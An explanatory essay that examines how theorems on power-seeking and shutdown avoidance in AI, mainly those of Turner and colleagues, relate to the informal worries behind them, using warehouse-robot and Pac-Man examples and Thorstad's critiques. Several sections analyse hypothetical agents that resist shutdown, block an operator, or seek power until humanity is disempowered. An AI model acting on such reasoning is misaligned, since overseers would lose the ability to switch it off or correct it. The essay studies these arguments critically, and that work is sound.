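# When a theorem answers a narrower question than the AI risk worry behind it

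## From a worry to a theorem and back

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people can prevent it. Many of the field's main concerns began as informal arguments. One of the best known, which Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell have each put forward, is that highly intelligent machines would tend to seek power in pursuit of their goals and might end up with power over people. Sceptics answer that this argument anthropomorphises machines, which need not share the human desire for control. The two sides can mean different things by "power", "goal" or "intelligent" without noticing, which makes it hard to make progress on the dispute in ordinary prose.

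Some researchers turn the concern into mathematics by describing an artificial agent and its surroundings exactly, then proving theorems about the description. There are now theorems on whether agents seek power, whether they let people switch them off, whether anyone can verify in advance that a program is safe, and what it means for a system to exploit a flaw in its reward. But a correct proof can still answer a narrower question than the one that prompted the work.

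### Four steps out, one step back

The research starts with a worry, an informal concern about AI. The researcher sharpens the worry into a target claim, a sentence that could be true or false and that specifies which systems it covers, in which situations, and to what degree. The researcher then builds a formal model, the mathematical objects and assumptions that stand in for the AI system and its surroundings, and proves a theorem about that model.

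Choosing a model before stating the target claim can hide important distinctions. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three increasingly strong claims behind the thesis of instrumental convergence, which is roughly that certain means, such as survival and resources, serve a wide range of final goals. Goal Realization is the claim that having these things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, across many goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that the agents would pursue them to such a degree that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad gives the example that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. A proof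 of Goal Realization would therefore leave both stronger claims open, and he argues that the case for AI catastrophe needs the strongest one.

The return step comes after the proof, when somebody takes the theorem as evidence about the original worry. The theorem concerns only the model, so this step needs further statements that connect the model to real systems. An unproved statement of this kind is called a bridge premise. It may well be true, and there may be good evidence for it, but that evidence has to come from outside the proof.

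### A model with three states

Much of this research uses a Markov decision process, or MDP, a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects reward in each state. For example, a warehouse robot might have three states: Ready, Working and Off. It can move from Ready to either Working or Off. When it is Working, it can stay there or return to Ready, but it cannot leave Off.

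A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. To compare policies, we add up the rewards each one collects over time, usually with a discount so that later rewards count for less. With a discount rate of 0.9, a reward one step away is multiplied by 0.9, a reward two steps away by 0.81, and so on. An optimal policy has the highest possible total, or the highest expected total if the outcomes of actions are partly random.

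Suppose the robot starts in Ready, and suppose exactly one of the three states carries a reward of 1 while the others carry 0. Going to Working and staying there, when Working carries the reward, yields 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which sums to 9. The other totals come out the same way:

| What the robot does from Ready | Reward on Working | Reward on Ready | Reward on Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to Working and stays | **9** | 1 | 0 |
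| Shuttles between Working and Ready | 4.7 | **5.3** | 0 |
| Goes to Off | 0 | 1 | **9** |

The bold figures mark the optimal policies. For two of these three reward functions, the optimal policy never enters Off, which is a very small theorem. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a similar but far more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

Concluding from the table that most warehouse robots will resist attempts to switch them off requires at least three bridge premises. First, real robots would have to behave like optimal policies for some reward function. Second, the process that gives a robot its reward function would have to treat the three states more or less alike, whereas a designer might deliberately reward Off. Third, "never enters Off" would have to mean the same as "resists attempts to switch it off". The third premise looks harmless but is the weakest,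 because nobody in the model is trying to switch the robot off. The model only has an Off state that the robot may or may not choose to enter.

Turner and colleagues are open about some of their bridge premises. They offer optimal policies as "a reasonable formalization" of highly intelligent agents, and they leave it to future work to extend the theory to the policies that real systems learn.

### Three different complaints

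Critics of a safety theorem can have quite different things in mind, and arguments go in circles when people run them together.

One complaint is that the proof is wrong. In the robot's case, that would mean an error in the table, such as an entry that has the robot waiting in Ready, which the model's rules forbid. Checking the proof settles this kind of complaint, and a computer can often do it.

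Another complaint is that the assumptions are false of real systems. A real robot has far more than three states, does not know exactly where each action leads, and does not compute the best possible policy. This is true, but every model contains some falsehoods, and the complaint matters only if the result changes when the false assumption is dropped. The usual answer is to prove the theorem again under weaker assumptions, or to run an experiment.

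The remaining complaint is that the theorem is about a robot that does not switch itself off, while the worry was about a robot that stops a person from switching it off. This complaint applies even if the proof is correct and some robot fits the model perfectly. Adding more states or some randomness would make the model more realistic but would not solve this problem.

These last two complaints are not perfectly distinct, since a critic could describe the missing operator as a false assumption that no operator exists. A workable way to tell them apart is to suppose that all the model's assumptions are true and ask whether the target claim would follow. If it would, the dispute is about the assumptions. Otherwise, the theorem has the wrong conclusion for the purpose, and making the model more realistic would not change that.

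Thorstad makes a complaint of this kind about Turner and colleagues, which he calls "premise shifting". He does not dispute their mathematics. He thinks their argument most naturally supports the claim that an agent whose goals would disempower humanity will also resist shutdown. But the case for catastrophe needed a reason to expect agents with such goals.

The mismatch can occur even in ordinary mathematical work. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines an AI tool that proves inequalities for mathematicians. He divides its development into five stages (define the desired behaviour, measure it, train, test, deploy) and traces each failure to the stage that caused it. In one failure, the tool returns a correct formal proof of a statement weaker than the mathematician intended. Levine attributes this to the definition stage. Someone had specified the wrong goal, so making the tool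 better at finding proofs would not have fixed the problem.

### Carnap, Strawson and changing the subject

Philosophers argued over the same difficulty decades ago. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap described a method he called explication, which replaces a vague concept (the explicandum) with an exact one (the explicatum). Astronomers did this in 2006 when they adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, Carnap thought an explication could not be simply correct or incorrect, because the old concept is too vague for the new one to match it exactly. He asked instead that the new concept meet four requirements to a sufficient degree.

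His own example, which Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy*, sets out in detail, is the replacement of "warmer", as a matter of sensation, by "temperature". The requirements apply as follows:

- **Similarity:** the new concept can do duty in most cases where people used the old one. When one thing feels warmer than another, it usually has the higher temperature.
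- **Exactness:** explicit rules govern its use. Thermometers supply them for temperature.
- **Fruitfulness:** it helps scientists to state general laws, such as the ideal gas law.
- **Simplicity:** the rules for using it, and the laws in which it figures, are simple.

Carnap did not weigh these equally. He cared most about fruitfulness and allowed "considerable differences" between the old concept and the new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap gives his example of zoologists who stopped counting whales as fish, against common usage, because the new classification served biology better. But he wanted people to clarify the old concept informally before replacing it, with examples of uses they meant and uses they did not. Writing out a target claim is much the same exercise.

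P. F. Strawson objected to explication in a 1963 volume of essays on Carnap's philosophy. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the workings of the human heart. To replace everyday concepts with exact scientific ones, he wrote, is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". Pinder reconstructs the reasoning with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Neither of them seems mistaken, yet the plate surely cannot be both warm and cold, so perhaps it is neither. Replacing "warm" and "cold" with "temperature" removes the puzzle, since a thermometer reading need not agree with anyone's sensations, but it doesn't explain why the puzzle seemed convincing.

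Carnap replied in the same volume that natural language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, a precision cutting instrument, and no one accuses him of evading the problem of using a pocketknife correctly. The philosopher Patrick Maher, who generally sides with Carnap, thought this reply failed because Strawson's questioner wants to understand natural language itself, while the bacteriologist has no question about the pocketknife.

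Someone who worries about power-seeking machines is probably closer to the bacteriologist. They mainly want to know what the machines will do, and would happily replace the everyday word "power" with a more precise concept. Carnap's reply therefore works better for AI researchers than it did for Carnap. But if the precise concept picks out different behaviour from the behaviour people feared, Strawson's complaint applies in full.

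Strawson also made a point that gets less attention. He argued that even when an exact concept stays close to the everyday one, someone has to explain in plain language how the two are related, and that these remarks "give life and meaning to the whole enterprise". Bridge premises are remarks of this sort. Pinder reports that Maher suggested three ways in which work on an exact concept can still help us understand the vague one. Trying to formalize a sentence often exposes an ambiguity in it. If the two concepts have agreed in other known cases, that is some reason to expect them to agree in the new one. And we can translate the proof back into everyday terms and check whether it is still persuasive.

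For the robot, the translation is roughly that only one of the three places it might want to be is Off, so a robot with a randomly chosen favourite will usually prefer somewhere else. This is quite persuasive about where the robot would like to be, but it doesn't help predict what the robot would do to a person reaching for the switch. Defending a formal definition by its agreement with other cases is also harder for advanced AI, because researchers have few clear examples of the feared behaviour to compare it with.

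### What a formalization leaves out

Narrowing a question is not a mistake in itself. *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization* (Dutilh Novaes and Reck, 2015) traces the idea of a deductive argument through ancient Greek logic. The idea began in the live debates of Plato's Academy, where speakers argued by analogy and example as well as by deduction. Aristotle's definition of a *syllogismos* kept only arguments whose conclusions follow by necessity. His formal system covered only those with two premises and sentences of forms such as "All A is B". Each step made the idea more exact but left out some arguments, and modern logicians would probably not want to undo either step.

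The "paradox" in their title is that a good formalization has to be faithful to its target and also reveal something new about it. We would learn nothing from a formal version that matched the informal idea in every respect. So every model leaves something out, and an omission alone is not an objection. A critic has to show that the omitted part mattered to the target claim.

Leaving out information that experts consider relevant sometimes does no harm. Dutilh Novaes and Reck cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed studies that compared expert judgement with simple statistical formulas. In a typical study, trained counsellors predicted students' first-year grades using a 45-minute interview, school grades, several aptitude tests and a four-page personal statement. The formula used only school grades and one aptitude test, which left out nearly everything the counsellors thought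 relevant, but it was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors.

The students' grades arrived at the end of the year, and anyone could compare them with the forecasts. Safety researchers rarely get such a clear check. They can't test a theorem about machines disempowering humanity in a comparable way, so people have to judge its omissions by argument and by experiments on less dangerous systems.

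That judgement is easy to put off. In *Traps of formalization in deconfusion*, Shimi (2021), an alignment researcher who trained in theoretical computer science, describes the temptation. (Deconfusion, in a definition Demski quotes in *Deconfusion*, means becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident.) The researcher rushes out an ad hoc definition, studies it, and is so relieved to be doing real mathematics again that he never properly checks whether the definition fits the idea. Shimi says he did this in a post on goal-directedness, until a colleague pointed it out. He still calls formalization invaluable because it keeps an idea fixed long enough for people to examine it, and he urges researchers from philosophy and the social sciences, who tend to distrust it, to build more formal models.

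## The theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power

Omohundro warned in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, whatever their designers had built them to do. Bostrom gave instrumental convergence its standard form in 2012. He wrote that certain means would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Marvin Minsky had imagined a machine that turns the whole planet, people included, into computing hardware so that it can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a goal that includes nothing about power or people.

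In the introduction to his series of posts *The Causes of Power-seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner explains that this is alarming because staying alive and gaining resources "seem to involve taking power from humans". He then asks where the tendency to do these things comes from, when it occurs and how strong it is. Turner and colleagues answer these questions for one kind of idealized agent, which follows an optimal policy in a Markov decision process with finitely many states.

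### Counting visits

To show how the theorems work, we can add a few states to the warehouse robot example. From Ready, the robot can go either to Off or to the Floor. From the Floor, it can go to Packing, Sorting or Loading. Off and the three jobs are permanent.

Turner and colleagues describe a policy by how often it puts the agent in each state, with later visits counting for less. They call this list of numbers a visit distribution. With a discount rate of 0.9, a robot that goes to the Floor and then packs forever makes 1 visit to Ready, 0.9 visits to the Floor and 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 8.1 visits to Packing. A robot that goes straight to Off makes 1 visit to Ready and 9 to Off. In symbols, a policy π that starts from state s has the visit distribution

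f(π, s) = e(s₀) + γ e(s₁) + γ² e(s₂) + ...

where γ is the discount rate, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent passes through, and e(sₜ) is a list with a 1 in the place for state sₜ and 0 everywhere else. If the environment is partly random, each term is an expected value.

To find a policy's value, we multiply each state's visits by that state's reward and add the results. If the rewards are 0.2 for Ready, 0.5 for the Floor and 0.8 for Packing, the packing policy has a value of 0.2 + 0.45 + 6.48 = 7.13. Because the visits don't depend on the rewards, we can study an agent's options, meaning the visit distributions open to it, without knowing its goal.

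### What POWER measures

Some philosophers think of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and Turner and colleagues adopt this view. The best total an agent can collect from a state shows how well it can achieve one goal from there. The average of that figure over many reward functions shows how well it can achieve goals in general. With two adjustments, this average is what they call POWER:

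POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted total reward available from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E averages over the researcher's chosen collection of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's present state, which it can't change. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

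Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. In Off, the robot collects the same reward r at every step. With γ at 0.9, its total is 10r. Subtracting the present reward leaves 9r, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives r. The average value of r is 1/2, so Off has a POWER of 1/2. On the Floor, the robot can choose the best of three jobs, so the same arithmetic gives the highest of three random numbers. The highest of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1), so the Floor has a POWER of 3/4.

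The definition assumes that the agent always finds the best policy, which gives some odd results. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy under which you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They sketch a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about.

POWER also depends heavily on which reward functions go into the average. If the only one included rewards being in Off, then Off has the highest POWER of any state. So to say that one state has more POWER than another without specifying the reward functions, we need a way to talk about reward functions in general.

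### Shuffling the rewards

Their solution is to take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. If the robot's six states have six different rewards, there are 720 possible assignments. A statement holds for "most" reward functions when, whichever rewards we start with, at least as many assignments make it true as make the opposite true. They apply the same rule to probability distributions over reward functions. This sense of "most" is weak because an even split is enough, although Turner and colleagues also give conditions under which the split cannot always be even.

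The proof works by swapping rewards between states. If a robot maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, only the permanent states matter. Swapping the rewards of Off and Packing turns any assignment in which Off has the highest reward of the four permanent states into one in which Packing does. Different assignments stay different after the swap, so at least as many favour Packing as favour Off. The same is true of Sorting and Loading. A direct count confirms this, with Off best in 180 of the 720 assignments, or one in four, and going to the Floor best in the other 540.

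A single swap guarantees only the even split. The robot's three-to-one ratio comes from having three jobs to swap with. Turner and colleagues ask whether a million swaps would guarantee a stronger tendency than one, and leave the question open.

### The two main theorems

One theorem, which we can call the options theorem, holds at every discount rate. If the visit distributions available from state A include a relabelled copy of those available from state B, then A has at least as much POWER as B for most reward functions. The theorem ignores visit distributions that are never uniquely best, and the relabelling has to work by swapping pairs of states. A companion result is that an action tends to be optimal if it opens up a relabelled copy of everything another action does. For this result to apply, the agent must have no way to reach the states that either action leads to except by choosing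 one of the two actions now.

Turner and colleagues call the symmetries this requires "hard-to-satisfy", and the robot's fork lacks them, because no relabelling turns 9 visits to Off into 0.9 visits to the Floor and 8.1 to Packing. The lack of symmetry matters because a robot that counts only its next reward would compare Off with the Floor itself, and each would be better half the time.

The other theorem, the long-run theorem, applies to agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future. It describes each policy by its long-run pattern, which is the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. Suppose the long-run patterns on one side of a choice include a relabelled copy of those on the other side, and neither side shares any states with the remaining patterns that could be best. Then the agent tends to end up on the larger side. The robot's fork does meet these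 conditions.

The result about shutdown is a corollary. If there are at least two states where an agent can stay forever, average-maximizing agents tend not to end up in any particular one of them. They may still pass through it, as a robot may cross the middle of a room without tending to idle there. But an agent can never leave a terminal state, so entering one means ending up there. Designers often represent shutdown as a terminal state, and in such models these agents tend to avoid it altogether. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, moving left means death, and most reward functions favour not moving left, even though the great majority of them look nothing like the game's real score.

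Thorstad instead derives shutdown avoidance from the options theorem, for every discount rate. The derivation doesn't quite work, because his example fails the theorem's conditions for the same reason the robot's fork does. He says he leaves out the corollary to spare readers some mathematics, and none of his objections depend on the difference.

### Which environments qualify

Turner at first drew a stronger conclusion from an early version of the mathematics, that agents seek out the states with the most power. He withdrew it in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, after Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy noticed a problem. In an example Shah suggested, you can go to college and then choose between two careers, or you can go to trade school, which leads to a third career, and can still attend college afterwards. Trade school gives you more power because it keeps all three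 careers open. But if every ranking of the careers is equally likely, two times out of three the best career needs only college, and you would go there directly.

Turner and colleagues include a similar case in an appendix. One action leads to a POWER of 3/4 but is optimal with probability 1/3, while the other leads to a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. So even in the model, optimal policies don't always seek POWER.

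A critic on the forum where Turner discussed the drafts extended this point with the example of a one-way street with five parking bays. At each bay the robot can stay or drive on, but it can't reverse, and the fifth bay is Off. With uniform random rewards and a discount rate close to 1, POWER falls from 5/6 at the first bay to 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and finally 1/2. Staying at the first bay keeps the most POWER, but it is optimal only when that bay has the highest reward, which happens one time in five, so under most reward functions the optimal policy is to drive on towards Off.

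Turner replied that most reward functions also favour stopping before the robot gets there. He was right about that too, in four cases out of five. The critic was asking which action is optimal now, and Turner was talking about where the robot ends up. Turner agreed that his draft should have explained when the two match. The version that Turner and colleagues published explains that the theorems apply together at a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns. The street has no fork, because waiting at one bay doesn't stop the robot from driving on later.

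Shutdown always creates a fork, since a robot that is off for good can't do anything else. Acquiring resources is less clear, because agents can often undo it. Another result in the paper limits how much POWER can differ between two states when the agent can move between them in either direction in one step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount rate of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. If a very patient agent can buy a truck today and sell it tomorrow, buying it hardly changes the agent's POWER. The theorems are therefore a better guide to survival than to accumulating resources, the other half of Omohundro's concern.

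The same critic also imagined a version of Pac-Man in which a ghost moves at random. Dying now leads to one game-over screen with certainty, while staying alive could lead to any of many screens, because the screen also shows where the ghosts are. Relabelling can't turn a certainty into a spread of probabilities, so the long-run theorem doesn't apply. Turner expected environments that nearly have the right symmetries to behave in nearly the same way, which seems plausible, but the paper leaves such cases to future work.

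The objection I find hardest to dismiss concerns the choice of states. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner quotes someone who imagines a student writing up every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, two different histories never lead to the same state, and the diagram of states becomes a tree that keeps branching. The same-sized tree lies ahead of every state, so with independent random rewards every state has the same POWER, and optimal policies no longer tend to seek it.

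Turner answers that the states aren't up to the observer. Whoever builds an agent decides what information it receives and which actions it can send out, and these decisions, together with the task, determine the MDP. The suggestion that Pac-Man's game-over screen is secretly "5 googolplex" different states is a false factual claim about how the agent encodes the game. If it were true, he adds, dying immediately would be optimal for most reward functions.

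This deals with the charge that the theorems are subjective. It helps less with applying them to future AI systems, since nobody knows how those systems will encode the world. In the blog example, adding an unread blog can't change a robot's behaviour if its reward ignores the blog. But Turner accepted in the forum discussion that the tendency disappears when rewards can depend freely on such a log. He answered that the goals people would actually give an agent have more structure. He is probably right, but then the case for expecting agents to avoid shutdown depends partly on which goals are realistic, and the theorems don't establish that.

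### Dreamland

Thorstad proposes a fix that uses the same feature of the model. Instead of a single shutdown state, designers could give the agent a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent could move freely within it, doing things like counting sheep, but could never leave.

Suppose we replace the robot's Off state with six dormant states of this kind. There are now nine permanent states, and a dormant one has the highest reward in six out of nine assignments:

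| Choice at Ready | Permanent states | POWER after choosing | Share of assignments where it is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Floor, when the alternative is Off | 3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Dormancy | 6 | 6/7 | 6/9 |
| Floor, when the alternative is dormancy | 3 | 3/4 | 3/9 |

If only the number of dormant states changed, to 297, dormancy would be optimal in 99% of assignments, but the robot would be no more useful or dangerous than before.

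Thorstad calls his objection "threat durability", because a serious risk has to survive easy fixes. He thinks a defender can either accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case there is an easy fix, or say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the dormant states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer, but giving it means abandoning the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

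The first option is less damaging to the defender than it sounds. Turner had already accepted its logic for Pac-Man, and Dreamland would make a poor off switch because people want a robot that works until they tell it to stop. In the example, the robot goes dormant at the first opportunity in two thirds of the assignments, before packing any boxes. A Dreamland attractive enough to make shutdown acceptable may also make the robot useless.

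The second option does more damage. If the robot's reward depends only on how many boxes it packs, all six dormant states are worth the same, so we should count them as one. Dormancy is then best in one case out of four, as Off was. But we should treat the jobs the same way. If Packing, Sorting and Loading are equally valuable, they also count as one, and dormancy is best in half of cases. The figure of three quarters therefore depends on how finely the reward distinguishes between working states, which we can't learn by counting states.

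### Values the agent might have had

Thorstad also doubts that we can infer anything about behaviour from the count, even when everyone agrees on the states. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of two states in a room on the left, and 1 to each of two states in a room on the right. It shuts itself down. If we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, it goes right instead. But the agent acts on the values it has, and is unaffected by the existence of other arrangements of the same numbers. Thorstad calls this the "motivational inertness" of permuted values.

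Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of the argument, separates two readings of "most". On the internal reading, it describes how a particular agent will act. This fails because the agent's calculation already includes any uncertainty it has about its rewards. On the external reading, it describes how easily designers or training could have produced an agent with different values. This could support a prediction, but only with a counting argument, which infers that "a real agent will probably do X" from "most possible goals favour X". That inference needs the same bridge premise as the three-state robot example. Here, the premise is that training is roughly as likely to produce the shuffled versions of a reward function as the original, and there is no general reason to believe this.

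Thorstad makes the point with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her, which he values at 1 and −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would rather rob her, but he doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of arrangements of values that favour a crime, but it barely changes the chance that he will commit one.

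Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They note that some arrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad forms of power-seeking. A defender could also say that the everyday worry doesn't depend on the shuffling. A company that buys a warehouse robot will reward it for packing boxes, and under that reward function Packing is better than Off. This is a good reason to expect some shutdown avoidance, but it was available before the theorem was proved.

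The old lady example also has a weakness, because Thorstad had a moral upbringing and the worry is about whether AI systems will acquire anything comparable. He offers some evidence that they will. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that it could recognize a terrible plan, but it is weaker evidence about what a system would do if it had a goal and the means to pursue it. Thorstad himself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation. So he has shown that counting arrangements is a poor way to estimate the risk, but not that the risk is small.

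### How far up the ladder the theorems reach

Thorstad's three claims, from weakest to strongest, are Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Bostrom's sentence covers only the first two, and uses the word "implying" to move from the first to the second.

The results about POWER belong on the lowest rung because POWER measures how well an agent can do across many goals. The results about optimal actions get part of the way to Goal Pursuit. They describe what an agent would do, but only if it follows an optimal policy, and "probably" here means "for most ways of shuffling the rewards". Turner and Tadepalli later relaxed the assumption of optimality, and Turner has since criticized treating reward functions as agents' goals. Neither theorem measures how far an agent would go, so reaching the highest rung requires further argument.

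The highest rung matters because of Joe Carlsmith's larger argument, which Thorstad is examining. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 it will be possible to build powerful AI agents, that there will be strong incentives to do so, and that it will be much harder to build aligned agents than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. He also argues that some of these misaligned systems will seek power over people, and that this will grow until all of humanity is disempowered, which will be a catastrophe. Instrumental convergence is supposed to explain why alignment is so hard and why misaligned systems would seek power.

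Thorstad's charge of premise shifting was that shutdown avoidance doesn't explain why an agent would try to disempower people. He considers two ways of filling the gap. The first is that an agent that wants to keep its options open will take as many resources as it can. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who replies that disempowering people might close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. The second is that the agents seek POWER and that POWER is dangerous in itself. But an agent could seek POWER to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Thorstad also notes that an agent that values shutdown most could seek power by shutting itself down. This odd result follows from the definition, which gives Off the highest POWER when the only reward is for being off.

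A defender can reasonably answer part of this objection. The theorems cover agents with harmless goals, such as the one that wants green tea, whereas Thorstad reads the result as a claim about agents whose goals would already disempower humanity. If agents with all sorts of harmless goals resist correction, people could lose control of them even though none of them set out to take it.

The defender can also put a person into the model. Suppose an operator walks up to the robot, which can either let itself be switched off or block the operator and go back to the Floor. Off is still one permanent state and there are still three jobs, so blocking is optimal in three assignments out of four. But this assumes that the robot can block the operator and that the operator doesn't come back with help. The long-run theorem also leaves out anything temporary, so even a huge one-off penalty for blocking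 would not change the result, though it might change the optimal choice for a less patient robot.

Turner and colleagues go a little further than their proofs. They write that "average-optimal agents would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible", although no one in their examples tries to deactivate anything. They also conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking disempowers others.

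"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" acknowledges in its conclusion that real tasks usually hide some information from the agent, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that the results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". A forum critic complained that the title could still lead readers to believe the paper had proved this. Turner replied that he had hedged his claims more carefully than most other work he could recall, and that hedging can be excessive.

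## Attempts to bring the power-seeking result closer to real agents

No trained system follows an optimal policy, so a theorem about optimal policies may have little bearing on the systems people will build. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* re-examined the swapping argument to find what it requires of an agent, and showed that the proof depends less on optimality than it had appeared to.

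### Redirecting a decision

Suppose a procedure receives a setting, such as a reward function, and chooses between two groups of outcomes, A and B. Turner and Tadepalli call the procedure retargetable from A to B if, whenever a setting makes it favour A, shuffling the numbers in that setting can make it favour B. If n different shuffles always have this effect, and each leads to a different permissible setting, then among the shuffled versions of any setting, at least n times as many make the procedure favour B as favour A. This settles a question the first paper left open, by showing that more shuffles guarantee a stronger tendency to favour B.

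The example is again Pac-Man, who now either meets a ghost and dies, eats a cherry, or eats an apple. If the ghost has the highest value, swapping its value with the cherry's or the apple's makes him go to that fruit instead. Every assignment of values that favours death therefore has two counterparts that favour survival.

The argument doesn't require Pac-Man to pick the best ending. In the warehouse, Off has the lowest reward of the four permanent states in 180 of the 720 assignments, just as often as it has the highest, so a robot that seeks the least reward goes to the Floor in the other 540. A robot that picks one of the four states at random ends up on the Floor side three times in four, whatever the rewards are. Both robots are retargetable, as is one that seeks the most reward, though the random robot is only trivially so because it never favours Off. A robot that always chooses Off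 is not retargetable, because shuffling the rewards doesn't change what it does.

The wider theorem covers many more machines, but some of them are nothing like the ones people fear. Turner and Tadepalli count an agent as seeking power when it moves to states that keep many options open, so even the robot with the hat "tends to seek power", though it has no goal and wouldn't work around an obstacle.

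### Which room, or which button

A larger illustration is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Suppose the player has five moves available at the start and will die unless the first move is down the ladder. If the agent's rewards depend on the moves themselves, it tends to choose one of the other four and die. If they depend on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps, the agent tends to survive and leave the first room, because far more screens lie outside that room than inside it.

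The two forecasts are opposite only because we shuffle different things. Turner and Tadepalli say that retargeting over actions seems both less concerning and less useful than retargeting over final outcomes. People want AI systems that can work towards distant results, so retargeting over final outcomes is a fair guess about future systems, but that guess is a bridge premise about what people will build.

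For learning algorithms, the argument depends on how well they explore. DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room under any of the reward functions they consider, so no shuffle can send it elsewhere. Go-Explore, from 2021, explores far better and can probably be pointed at many different results. As an intermediate case, they imagine an algorithm that can reach three more rooms, one of which holds a sword. If it stays in the first room for the key, it must value the key more than the sword, and swapping the two values sends it out. (The example is a little loose. They also allow the agent to finish with both items, and then it would leave whenever both have positive value.)

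Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, meaning that designers can redirect them towards more outcomes, and so will tend to produce power-seeking agents. They attribute the safety of 2022's agents to incompetence, since an agent that couldn't learn to stay switched on against its designers' wishes wouldn't do so under any reward function. That explanation seems right as far as it goes, but designers can also redirect a retargetable method towards accepting shutdown. The theorem is a count of the available settings and doesn't show which one designers will pick. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results are not concerning if the AI is aligned with human interests, but add that nobody yet knows how to ensure this for highly intelligent agents.

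### Turner's second thoughts

By the time Turner announced this paper to other alignment researchers, he had come to reject the first paper's framing. He now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. He also wrote that both papers mistakenly treat reward as the thing a trained agent optimizes, the first strongly and the second to a lesser degree.

Turner and Tadepalli explain the mistake in a footnote to the second paper. During training, reward changes the network's internal weights and so affects how the network behaves in new situations, but this doesn't ensure that the finished agent will pursue reward outside training. The reward function is part of the training process, and the agent need not have a copy of it. A robot rewarded for packing boxes might end up with a goal involving boxes or a tidy floor, or with nothing we would recognise as a goal.

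Turner hesitated to publicise the sequel because he thought it might reinforce a picture of AI systems as utility maximizers, which he had come to see as subtly misguided. He still likes the mathematics and thinks the sequel, unlike the first paper, has a chance of applying to realistic training. But applying it would require an account of how the reward used in training relates to the goals the agent ends up with.

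### Goals that fit the training data

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that the agent comes out of training with a goal, which they model as a reward function that may differ from the one its trainers used. The goal only has to fit the training data, meaning that every action the agent takes in its training states is the best one according to that goal. They call the set of all such goals the training-compatible goal set.

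They illustrate it with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The training data therefore fit two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin in a later test, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Now suppose our robot finds itself in a warehouse it has never seen, with no route back to any familiar state. It can shut down, or it can go straight to one of three permanent jobs. Rewards are never negative. In this model Off pays only once, on arrival, while a job pays at every step. With a discount rate of 0.9, a job is worth ten times its reward. The swap argument then runs as follows:

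1. Start with a goal that makes shutting down the best choice. Off must have a much higher reward than any job. Say Off has 20 and Packing has 1, so that shutting down is worth 20 and packing is worth 10.
2. Swap the two rewards. Packing is now worth 200 and Off is worth 1, so the robot should stay on.
3. Check the new goal against the training data. Both states are new to the robot, so the swap changes nothing about its behaviour in training, and the new goal fits just as well as the old one.
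4. Do the same with Sorting and Loading. Each goal that favours shutdown now has three different counterparts that favour staying on.
5. Assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits. The robot then avoids shutdown with a probability of at least 3/4.

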